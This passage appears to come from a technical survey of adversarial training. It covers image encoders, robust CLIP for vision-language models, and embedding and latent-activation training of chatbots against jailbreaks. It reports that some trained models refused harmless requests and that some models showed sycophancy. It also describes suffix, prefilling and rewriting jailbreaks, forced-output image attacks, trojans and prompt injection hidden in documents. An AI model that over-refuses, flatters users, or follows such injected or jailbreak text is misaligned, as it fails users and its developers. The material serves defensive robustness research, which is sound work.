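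TRADES is still a standard baseline. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, compares its method with TRADES at the original settings, β = 6 and ten PGD steps. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) moves the KL term into the attack, which maximises the sum of the cross-entropy loss and the divergence from the clean output. In the example with u and v, that sum is 3.99 at u and 1.06 at v, so this attack would choose u, as adversarial training does.

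## Stable hidden representations

VAT and TRADES stabilise a network's final outputs, so they protect only the task those outputs are used for. Many systems now use the same encoder, the part of a network that computes the representation φ(x), for several tasks, each with its own output layers. If a perturbation hardly changes φ(x), it should do little harm to performance on any of these tasks.

### From the encoder to the output

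The argument needs four premises. Let g be the output layers, which turn the representation into logits.

1. No perturbation in the norm ball moves the representation by more than r, so ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ r.
2. The output layers have Lipschitz constant K.
3. The margin at x is greater than √2 × Kr.
4. The prediction at x is correct.

The first two premises limit how far the logits can move:

‖g(φ(x + δ)) − g(φ(x))‖₂ ≤ K‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ Kr

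A change of length Kr in the logits can shrink the gap between two of them by at most √2 × Kr, which happens when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. If the margin is larger than that, the predicted class stays the same throughout the ball, and by the fourth premise it is the right class. For example, if r is 0.5 and K is 2, the logit vector moves by at most 1, so the gap shrinks by at most about 1.41. A margin of 1.5 is then large enough to guarantee the right class, but a margin of 1.2 is not.

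Only the product of r and K matters. Halving every number in the representation and doubling the weights of a linear output layer halves r and doubles K, but the network computes the same function and is just as easy to attack. Both numbers are also hard to establish for a large network. Attacking the encoder gives only a lower bound on r, and multiplying the constants of many layers can give a uselessly large bound on K, as it did for AlexNet. The argument explains why stable representations should help, but most of the methods below don't provide a certificate.

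A stable output does not imply a stable representation. Suppose the representation has two numbers and the output layer gives the second a weight of zero. The second number could jump from 0 to 1,000 without changing any logit. This is common, because a linear layer that computes ten logits from 2,048 hidden activations is unaffected by changes along at least 2,038 independent directions. Another task's output layer may depend on those directions, so an encoder that is robust on one task may not be robust on another.

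### Why stability alone leads to collapse

A constant encoder, which maps every input to the same vector, satisfies the first premise with r = 0 but is as useless as the constant classifier described earlier. This failure is called collapse. We can calculate the lowest average loss that a constant encoder could reach under each of the four common methods for preventing it.

| What training adds | Lowest loss for a constant encoder |
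|---|---|
| Reconstructing the input, with squared error | The total variance of the inputs |
| Labels, with ten equally common classes | ln 10, about 2.3 |
| Telling the input apart from N others | ln(N + 1) |
| Staying close to a frozen encoder, with squared distance | The total variance of the frozen encoder's representations |

In the third row, the network has to identify which of N + 1 representations comes from the same image. If they are all identical, its accuracy can be no better than chance.

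Another way to prevent collapse is to set targets that spread the inputs evenly over the network's outputs. Ntelemis, Jin and Thomas (2022) did this in *A Generic Self-Supervised Framework of Learning Invariant Discriminative Features*, where they trained a network to give the same output for two VAT-perturbed copies of an input. VAT perturbations work on any numerical input, so the researchers could use the method on images, audio, text and mass spectrometry data.

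### Reconstruction: the contractive autoencoder

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder computes a representation, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from it. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, added a penalty on the encoder's Jacobian, so that training minimises

reconstruction error + λ‖J(x)‖_F²

The squared Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of J. Random noise with standard deviation σ on every input moves the representation by a squared distance of about σ²‖J‖_F² on average. Even in the worst case, a small perturbation of length ε can move the representation by at most about ε‖J‖_F.

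Their encoder had a single layer of sigmoid units, h_j = sigmoid(w_j·x + b_j), for which the penalty is

‖J(x)‖_F² = Σ_j [h_j(1 − h_j)]² ‖w_j‖₂²

Training can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights or by pushing units towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is almost flat. With the same weights, a unit at 0.95 adds about 1/28 as much to the penalty as one at 0.5. On MNIST, 86% of the contractive encoder's units were below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 50% of a plain autoencoder's.

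Rifai and colleagues made the decoder use the same weights as the encoder, which prevents the encoder from shrinking the whole representation and the decoder from scaling it back up. The encoder can therefore contract only some directions. If it contracted a direction in which the training images vary substantially, neighbouring images would have nearly the same representation and the decoder would reconstruct them poorly. Contracting directions in which the images hardly vary adds little reconstruction error. The measured Jacobians fit this account, with fewer large singular values than those of the other autoencoders.

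Rifai and colleagues tested the features by using each encoder to initialize a classifier, which they then trained with labels. On MNIST, the test error was 1.14% with the contractive encoder, 1.18% with an autoencoder trained to remove Gaussian noise, and 1.78% with a plain autoencoder. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the error was 47.86% with the contractive encoder and 55.47% with the plain one. These experiments came two years before Szegedy and colleagues' paper and measured only clean accuracy. The contractive penalty, like the gradient penalties discussed earlier, measures the slope only at the training points.

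*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) applied the same formula to every layer of small classifiers. Over 960 training runs with various penalties, test accuracy averaged 76.70% with this penalty and 76.27% with no penalty. Some of the datasets had corrupted labels or Gaussian noise, but the experiments included no adversarial attacks.

### Labels: what adversarially trained classifiers encode

Adversarial training relies on labels to rule out collapse, and its loss has no term for the representation. By the argument above, its representations could still be unstable in every direction that the output layer ignores. In practice, they differ greatly from those of ordinary networks.

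Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, took the activations just before the final linear layer as the representation R(x). They chose a source image x₁ and a target image x₂, then altered the source to bring its representation as close as possible to the target's:

minimise ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂ over δ

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result still looked like the source, although its representation nearly matched that of the target, a completely different picture. The result looked like the target when the ResNet-50 had been adversarially trained. The search could also recover a recognisable version of the target from random noise, even when the target belonged to a class that the network had never seen in training.

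Another version of the search limited how far the source image could move. The ordinary network's representation came close to the target's after a small change to the image. The robust network's representation came close only when the limit was much larger than the ℓ2 budget of 3 used in training.

Stability explains part of this result. If the encoder's Lipschitz constant is L, moving the representation a distance D requires changing the image by at least D/L, so when L is small, the search has to change the image a lot. Stability doesn't ensure that the new image resembles the target, because a stable encoder could discard most of the detail and give many different images the same representation. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a network trained to ignore changes that people also ignore will tend to use features closer to human ones.

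Similar searches can edit images. Averaging two representations and searching for an image that matches the result gives a plausible blend of the two pictures, whereas averaging the pixels gives something that looks like a double exposure. Increasing a single activation can add stripes or red limbs to an animal. Most of this evidence is example pictures, although Engstrom and colleagues chose many of them at random. Robust training also lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images, from 76.13% for the ordinary network to 57.90% for the robust one.

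In *Brain-like Representational Straightening of Natural Movies in Robust Feedforward Neural Networks*, Toosi and Issa (2023) tested blending on short films, where the real intermediate frames are known. They interpolated between the representations of the first and last frames and searched for images whose representations matched the results. On a standard measure of image similarity, the images from robust networks were closer to the real frames than those from ordinary networks. Networks trained on images with Gaussian noise also did better than ordinary ones, so worst-case training isn't the only way to get this effect.

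### Transfer to new tasks

If robust networks learn more general features, those features might be useful for other tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They trained ordinary and robust networks on ImageNet and adapted them to 12 other image classification tasks, either by freezing the network and training only a new linear layer or by continuing to train the whole network. The table gives clean accuracy for five of the tasks and the average over all 12.

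| Task | Frozen: ordinary | Frozen: robust | Fully retrained: ordinary | Fully retrained: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Average of 12 | 68.46% | 73.61% | 86.58% | 87.33% |

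The robust networks did better even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. But more than half of the gain with frozen networks comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and without those two the average gain falls from 5.2 points to 2.7. Retraining the whole network reduces the average gain to 0.8 points. Salman and colleagues also chose the best training budget ε for each task, a setting the ordinary networks didn't have. They used separate runs for choosing and testing, so lucky selection doesn't account for the gains.

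The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other tasks. Salman and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a task in which a single pixel determines the class. The pixel is 0 for one class and a small value a for the other. An ordinary network's features can separate the two classes however small a is, but a network trained to ignore changes of size ε may fail to separate them if a is less than ε. Tasks that depend on fine detail would then need a small ε.

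Enlarging CIFAR images to ImageNet size spreads each pixel over many, so the differences between classes become larger. To test this explanation, Salman and colleagues shrank the images of every task to CIFAR size and enlarged them again. Accuracy then varied with ε in almost the same way on all the tasks as it did on CIFAR. They regard this as supporting evidence rather than proof, because resolution is only a rough measure of how fine the relevant details are.

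Ordinary accuracy still mattered for robust networks. Among six architectures trained with the same perturbation budget of 3, those that were more accurate on ImageNet transferred better to CIFAR-10. Robust networks were also better starting points than standard networks for detecting objects and outlining them in photographs.

### Contrast: robust encoders without labels

Contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels. SimCLR, a widely used version, makes two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each image and trains the network to match them up among copies of other images. If z and z⁺ are the vectors for the two copies, the z_i are the vectors for N other images and sim is cosine similarity, the loss is

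−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / (exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ_i exp(sim(z, z_i)/τ)) ]

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The sum over other images prevents collapse.

*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) introduced RoCL, a form of adversarial training based on contrastive learning. For each image, PGD searches for the perturbation that most increases the contrastive loss, so that the network confuses the image with a different one. Training then treats the perturbed image as another copy of the original and pulls their vectors together. Neither step uses class labels, which are needed only afterwards to train a linear classifier on top of the frozen encoder.

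On CIFAR-10, a SimCLR encoder had 91.25% clean accuracy and 0.63% accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. RoCL had 83.71% clean accuracy and 40.27% under the same attack. The same network adversarially trained with labels had 81.63% and 44.50%, so RoCL seemed to provide most of that robustness without using labels to train the encoder.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) retested RoCL in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* and got a similar 39.54% under PGD, but only 23.38% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (2022) reports 24.11% for RoCL under AutoAttack. These two independent tests show that PGD had overstated RoCL's robust accuracy by about 16 points.

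### Anchoring: copying a frozen encoder

The 2022 paper that retested RoCL also proposed an alternative, DeACL, which trains two encoders in sequence. The first is an ordinary SimCLR encoder, which is vulnerable to attacks and is frozen after training. The second is trained to give each clean image a representation pointing in the same direction as the frozen encoder's, while keeping the representations of clean and attacked images close together. The frozen encoder processes only clean images, so its vulnerability to attacks doesn't affect the second encoder's training.

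DeACL reached 45.31% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost twice RoCL's score, and 80.17% on clean images. Adversarial training with labels reached 46.19% under AutoAttack with the same type of network. The frozen encoder gives different images different targets, so the second encoder is unlikely to collapse. Adding a contrastive term at this stage lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 34.18%.

The split also saves time. Zhang and colleagues explain that learning without labels can take about ten times as many passes through the data as learning with them, and that adversarial training can make each pass take about seven times as long. Doing both at once therefore takes about 70 times as long as ordinary training, compared with about 17 times for doing them in turn. DeACL took 0.45 GPU-days, while RoCL took 3.18.

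Anchoring is especially useful when other systems already depend on the frozen encoder. The main example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million captioned images so that a picture and a matching description get similar vectors. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing the picture's vector with those of phrases such as "A photo of a dog". Vision-language models such as LLaVA, which answer questions about pictures, feed the output of CLIP's image encoder into a language model.

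TeCoA, an earlier method, made CLIP robust by adversarial training on ImageNet labels. Its loss depends only on the cosine similarity between an image's vector and the vectors of the 1,000 class names, so the image vector can still shift in ways that matter for other descriptions. Its length can also change, because cosine similarity ignores length. Tripling a vector leaves every cosine the same but moves the representation by twice its original length. LLaVA uses the vectors at their full length, so a change that has no effect on CLIP's classifications can disrupt LLaVA.

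Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed FARE, which anchors the whole vector. For each image x, the loss is

max_{‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε} ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_orig(x)‖₂²

where φ_orig is the original encoder and φ is the copy being trained. Suppose this loss is at most s². Every perturbed image then has a representation within s of the original one. So does the clean image, since δ = 0 is in the ball, and by the triangle inequality the clean and perturbed representations are within 2s of each other. A low loss thus makes the encoder stable, satisfying the first premise with r = 2s, and also keeps it compatible with systems built on the original.

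Schlarmann and colleagues proved a version of the second premise for CLIP's own classifications. If the representation moves by a distance D from an original vector of length ‖φ_orig(x)‖₂, its cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 2D/‖φ_orig(x)‖₂. Moving it by 5% of its original length therefore changes each similarity by at most 0.1. They did not prove such a bound for LLaVA, which has a language model after the encoder.

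They trained FARE without labels for two passes through ImageNet, using ten PGD steps per update. This took about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training. They then put the new encoder into LLaVA without changing anything else. In the table, the LLaVA score averages results on two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks, and the classification score averages accuracy on 13 datasets other than ImageNet. FARE and TeCoA each appear twice, with training budgets in brackets.

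| Image encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attacked at 4/255 | Classification, clean | Classification, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 61.6 | 19.0 | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 71.1 | 20.1 | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 55.2 | 24.0 | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 65.0 | 26.3 | 61.1% | 32.4% |

FARE's main advantage is on clean images, where it beats TeCoA by about 7 to 10 points. The two are much closer under attack, and TeCoA is ahead on classification at the smaller training budget. On ImageNet, whose labels TeCoA used, TeCoA's robust accuracy at 4/255 was 44.3% and FARE's was 33.3%.

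FARE's representations are far from perfectly stable, since an attack at 4/255 still cuts LLaVA's score from 65.0 to 26.3. FARE also preserved the original CLIP's representations less well on some datasets than on others. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% with the original CLIP to 18.3% with FARE. This may be because training kept the representations close to CLIP's only on ImageNet's pictures, which are mostly everyday photographs.

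The benefit was clearest when the attacker wanted an exact output. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce one of six chosen messages, such as advice to sell stocks or a link to a website. They attacked 25 images per message, with 10,000 steps on each image. With the original CLIP, all 150 attempts succeeded, even at a budget of 2/255. With FARE trained at 4/255, none succeeded at 2/255 or 4/255. Forcing an exact sentence is much harder than making a caption worse, so this result is consistent with the large drop in the table.

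Schlarmann and colleagues also tested images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With unaltered images, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests using the original CLIP and 13 using FARE. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, it complied with 24 using CLIP and 15 using FARE, and at 64/255, with 36 and 23. They call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness. A robust image encoder also doesn't protect against attacks in the text of a request. Defending against those attacks requires changes inside the language model, such as training it on perturbed activations.

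### Robust vision-language models in 2026

Researchers are still making CLIP robust and then reusing it. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) notes that most large vision-language models rely on CLIP's image encoder. It trains that encoder on attacks built from richer text descriptions, so that the attacks depend less on the exact wording. Like FARE, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) retrains the image encoder once and then uses it to replace the original in models such as LLaVA.

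*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes two alternatives to retraining the encoder. One learns new text prompts that match attacked images to their correct labels, and the other requires no training and defends the model only during use. The paper also describes a method that retrains the encoder with a KL penalty guided by the original CLIP. This penalty constrains output probabilities, so the representation can still change in directions that don't affect them, unlike with FARE's penalty.

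*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) audited vision-language models on classification, image segmentation and question answering, using images made difficult by natural variations. Robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. The encoder-to-output argument doesn't rule this out, because it covers only inputs inside a small norm ball, and natural changes in a scene usually fall far outside that ball. FARE had also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, so a robust encoder starts at a disadvantage when there is no attack.

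## Perturbing embeddings and activations in language models

Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by one level out of 256. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a token can only stay the same or become a different one. If we write each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, any two different tokens are √2 apart, so "good" is as far from "great" as from "terrible". Counting edits doesn't solve the problem, because inserting "not" is one edit but can reverse a sentence's meaning.

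Searching for the worst text is also hard. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker who may add 20 tokens to a prompt has 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible additions.

### Where to put the norm ball

*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) avoided this problem by perturbing word embeddings. A language model's first layer replaces each token with a vector of numbers, its embedding, and these numbers can change by any amount. With E(x) for the embeddings of a prompt x, the worst-case objective becomes

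min_θ E [ max_{‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(E(x) + δ), y) ]

where δ_i is the change to the embedding of token i. The ball can also go around hidden activations deeper in the network. If φ is the part of the network below that point and g is the part above it, the objective is

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(g_θ(φ_θ(x) + δ), y) ]

Researchers call this latent adversarial training. In both versions PGD can do the search, just as it does for images.

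The vectors in a small ball around a word's embedding usually don't correspond to any other word. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) tested this by matching each perturbed embedding to the token with the most similar embedding. It found that perturbations could substantially change the model's internal representations while the matched tokens stayed the same.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) calls an attacker who perturbs embeddings strictly stronger than one who edits text, because the first can make changes that no edit can. But a small ball around a word's embedding may contain no other word's embedding, and no perturbation inside it can add a token or reorder a sentence. A model could therefore have a low loss throughout the ball and still fail when someone rewords the prompt, so experiments are needed to show whether robustness to embedding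 perturbations carries over to text edits.

### Early methods improved ordinary accuracy

The first large language models trained this way were text classifiers, and the aim was mostly to make them more accurate. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) added a consistency penalty while fine-tuning a pretrained model on a new task. The penalty is the KL divergence in both directions between the model's outputs for the original and perturbed embeddings, so it closely resembles the penalties in VAT and TRADES. A second penalty discourages large changes in the model's outputs from one update to the next.

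On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, SMART raised the accuracy of the language model BERT from 63.5% to 71.2% on a task about whether one sentence implies another, but only from 92.9% to 93.0% on classifying film reviews. Gains were generally larger on tasks with little training data, which fits the method's purpose of preventing overfitting. The gains came from both penalties together, so they don't measure the effect of the perturbations alone.

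FreeLB uses ordinary adversarial training on embeddings, but also collects weight gradients during the search for a perturbation. Every PGD step needs a backward pass to find the next perturbation, and the same pass can compute the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these weight gradients over all the steps, then updates the weights once. It raised the overall GLUE score of BERT from 78.3 to 79.4 and of RoBERTa, a stronger model, from 88.5 to 88.8.

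Zhu and colleagues chose to study accuracy on ordinary text rather than security. They note that adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on clean inputs, the opposite of its effect on language models. This may be because a small ball around a word's embedding contains no other words, so the model never has to ignore a meaningful change. In images, a perturbation within a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes what the image shows.

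### Training chatbots on perturbed embeddings

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. R2D2, an early defence, trained a model on jailbreaks found by searching for a harmful suffix, a string of tokens added to the end of a request. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, calculated that each search took 2,570 forward and backward passes, compared with 20 for a ten-step embedding attack. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needed at least 299 times as many passes as their methods. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the efficiency of embedding attacks to projected gradient descent (PGD).

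Each training example has a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes ŷ most likely. The first of the two methods, CAT, then minimises

−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y′ | x′)

where x′ and y′ are an ordinary request and a helpful answer to it. The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. Without the third, the model could do well by refusing everything, much like the constant classifier.

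The second term has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of ŷ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ lowers the loss by another 23, although the answer was already extremely unlikely. In early experiments, models stopped answering harmless requests when training pushed this term too far, so Xhonneux and colleagues sharply reduced its effect beyond a cutoff.

Their other method, CAPO, compares the trained model f with the original model f₀:

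h = log [f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x)] − log [f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x)]

The loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so training aims to make the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer e² (about 7.4) times what they are in the original model, which is given only the clean prompt. Because h has a finite target, CAPO does not need a separate set of helpful answers.

Xhonneux and colleagues set ε between 5% and 30% of the average size of an embedding. They then tested the models with real text attacks on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. In the table, "rewriting" means an attack in which another language model repeatedly rephrases the request.

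| Model | Training | Harmless requests answered | Suffix attack success | Rewriting attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | Original | 100% | 70% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 100% | 5% | 15% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 100% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
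| Mistral 7B | CAT | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

Every trained model resisted suffix attacks much better, although none had seen one in training. Resistance to rewriting improved less consistently. CAT made no difference to it for Phi-3-Mini and little for Mistral. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO's training without perturbations, suffix attacks succeeded about as often as before training, so the perturbations caused the gain.

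The methods also differed in how much they reduced helpfulness. Phi-3-Mini trained with CAT refused about a third of a set of harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", that had the same grammar as the harmful ones. The model trained with R2D2 did worse, answering only 42.5% of them. Standard tests had missed this problem because they often leave out the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a conversation, and the R2D2 model refused much less often without it.

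### Perturbing hidden activations

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) moved the perturbation into the hidden layers. They reasoned that activations represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so perturbing them might trigger failures that developers had not thought of. They chose the perturbations only to make the model do worse on examples of good behaviour. They used the method to remove trojans, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular input, and to defend against types of attack left out of training.

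In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker a specific target, such as a harmful answer. The attacker perturbed the residual stream, the activations that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. It did this at four layers at once, with a separate limit on the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation at each layer, and changed only the activations for the prompt.

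The table shows results for Llama-3 8B. The combined method adds embedding and activation attacks to ordinary refusal training. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

| Test | Original | Refusal training | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting attack success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling attack success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Suffix attack success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
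| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The combined method was the most robust and still answered almost every harmless request, but its general knowledge score fell by 2.5 points. The method used nine times as much compute as refusal training. In a separate comparison on Llama-2, R2D2 used 6,558 times as much.

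The Llama-3 results don't show how much the activation attacks contributed, because the comparison didn't include a model trained with embedding attacks alone. The Llama-2 experiments did, and adding activation attacks improved average robustness. Sheshadri and colleagues found that training with an untargeted attacker, like the one Casper and colleagues used, defended about as well as training with a targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others. They could still jailbreak the Llama-3 model by hand.

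A limit on the size of activation perturbations is also hard to interpret, because a network can rescale its activations without changing its answers. Training could in principle enlarge the activations, which would reduce the effect of a fixed-size perturbation without making the model more robust to changes in its input text.

### Consistency between real prompts

Another option is to train on text changes the model should ignore, rather than on perturbations bounded by a norm. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired each clean prompt with a "wrapped" version of it. The wrapper might be a jailbreak around a harmful request, or a user's wrong opinion added to a factual question. They compared two ways of training the model to treat both prompts alike.

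Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and training then teaches it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on hidden activations and minimises

average over layers and tokens of ‖h_θ(wrapped) − h_original(clean)‖²

where h is the residual stream. Like FARE, ACT anchors the new representation to a frozen copy of the old one. It compares only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position was unstable.

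Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help by copying a small model's activations from the clean prompt into its run on the wrapped one. This raised the share of questions on which the model avoided adopting the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Copying activations from a single layer raised it only to 65%.

Both training methods reduced this tendency to agree with the user, known as sycophancy. Gemma 3 27B avoided it on 67.8% of questions before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT, and its accuracy on MMLU rose slightly. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started at 86.0%, BCT gained about three points and ACT less than one. The two methods differed far more on jailbreaks:

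| Model | Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Original | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Original | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
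| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped most jailbreaks, but Gemini then refused about a quarter of the 191 harmless requests. These requests were chosen because they look harmful, so the refusal rate in everyday use would probably be lower. The set is also too small to measure small differences reliably. Irpan and colleagues expect adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would reduce the refusals.

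BCT and ACT also changed the models in different ways. During BCT, the activations for clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart even as the answers became more alike. ACT brought the activations together but hardly made the clean answer more likely, possibly because the model can still attend to the wrapper while generating its answer, when ACT does not constrain the activations.

Consistency training also depends on the model answering the clean prompt correctly. Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the clean request, because training on the others could have made it consistently unsafe.

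### How the cost grows with model size

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) estimated how much of a model's training compute is needed to defend it. If that share grew with model size, robustness would become less practical for larger models. The estimate used public data on Pythia language models that other researchers had turned into text classifiers and adversarially trained. These experiments used token-level text attacks, not embedding perturbations. The main task was spam detection, with eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters.

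Canale measured the compute spent on defence, including the search for attacks, until the attack success rate fell to 10% or less and stayed there at the next test. Clean accuracy also had to stay within two points of its starting value. All 16 training runs reached the target, and the compute they needed grew with the number of parameters N as

compute ∝ N^0.60

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much defence compute. All the Pythia models had read the same amount of text in pretraining, so their pretraining compute grew in proportion to N. The defence's share of it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Estimates for the other three tasks ranged from 0.35 to 0.49.

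The exponent may be too low. Small models went through up to 60 rounds of training against attacks that gradually grew stronger, while the largest had five rounds and faced strong attacks sooner. This probably made defending the small models seem to require more training than it did. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but an estimate from them alone is too uncertain to be useful, with an interval of −0.37 to 0.87.

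None of this held for models trained on a weaker attack that tries random tokens. Canale found that no model of any size reached the 10% target against the stronger attack. The lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task. More compute did not make up for training on the weaker attack, at least within the range tested.

Canale also ran new experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. One used BCT to reduce sycophancy and gave an exponent of 0.89, but this estimate is too uncertain to show whether the cost grows more slowly than model size.

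### Does robustness carry over to new wording?

In a small comparison by Xhonneux and colleagues, a model's loss under embedding attacks almost perfectly predicted its loss under suffix attacks (r = 0.99). This suggests that embedding attacks, unlike some other training attacks, are neither too weak nor too different from the real attack. But the reported p-value, 0.0075, is what a correlation this strong would give with only four models.

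When the harmful requests were reworded politely, the attack success rate on Mistral was 42.5% before CAT and 15% after it, so much of the robustness carried over. On Gemma, however, the rate rose from 5% to 10% after CAPO. The automatic grader missed several harmful answers, so the true rates may be higher.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models are still vulnerable to simple rewording. A model can resist an elaborate optimised attack and still answer the same harmful request when it is in the past tense or another language. Embedding attacks address only one of the two sources of error that Hu and colleagues identify, which is that the search may miss the worst perturbation near a training prompt. The other is that the training prompts may leave out whole ways of making a request.

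Their remedy is to generate more prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful answer, the model writes requests that could have led to it. They produced 1,000 candidates for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 that worked best, and applied embedding attacks to those. This made models considerably more robust than earlier methods did. Embedding attacks therefore seem useful as part of training, even if they cannot replace varied text. *MixAT* (2025) similarly found that combining embedding attacks with text attacks gave more robust models than either alone.

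Hu and colleagues also set ε to infinity and let the number of search steps limit the attack. This leaves fewer settings to tune, but the changes no longer have to be small. They define a robust chatbot as one that avoids harmful content whatever the prompt, so a perturbed prompt does not need to keep its original meaning. However, a perturbed harmful request could come to resemble a harmless one, which the model would then learn to refuse. To limit such side effects, they add a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original model's.

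In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report the most negative result for training on embedding attacks. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. For Llama-3.1 8B, they inserted ten trainable vectors into the hidden instructions and optimised them during training. On a standard set of injections, attacks succeeded 98.1% of the time against the undefended model, 1.8% after training on fixed text attacks, and between 2.2% and 7.0% after six versions of embedding training. Optimising the vectors for more steps made the embedding-trained models more secure but less capable. In one version, going from five steps to ten cut accuracy on a test of advanced knowledge from 45.2% to 25.9%.

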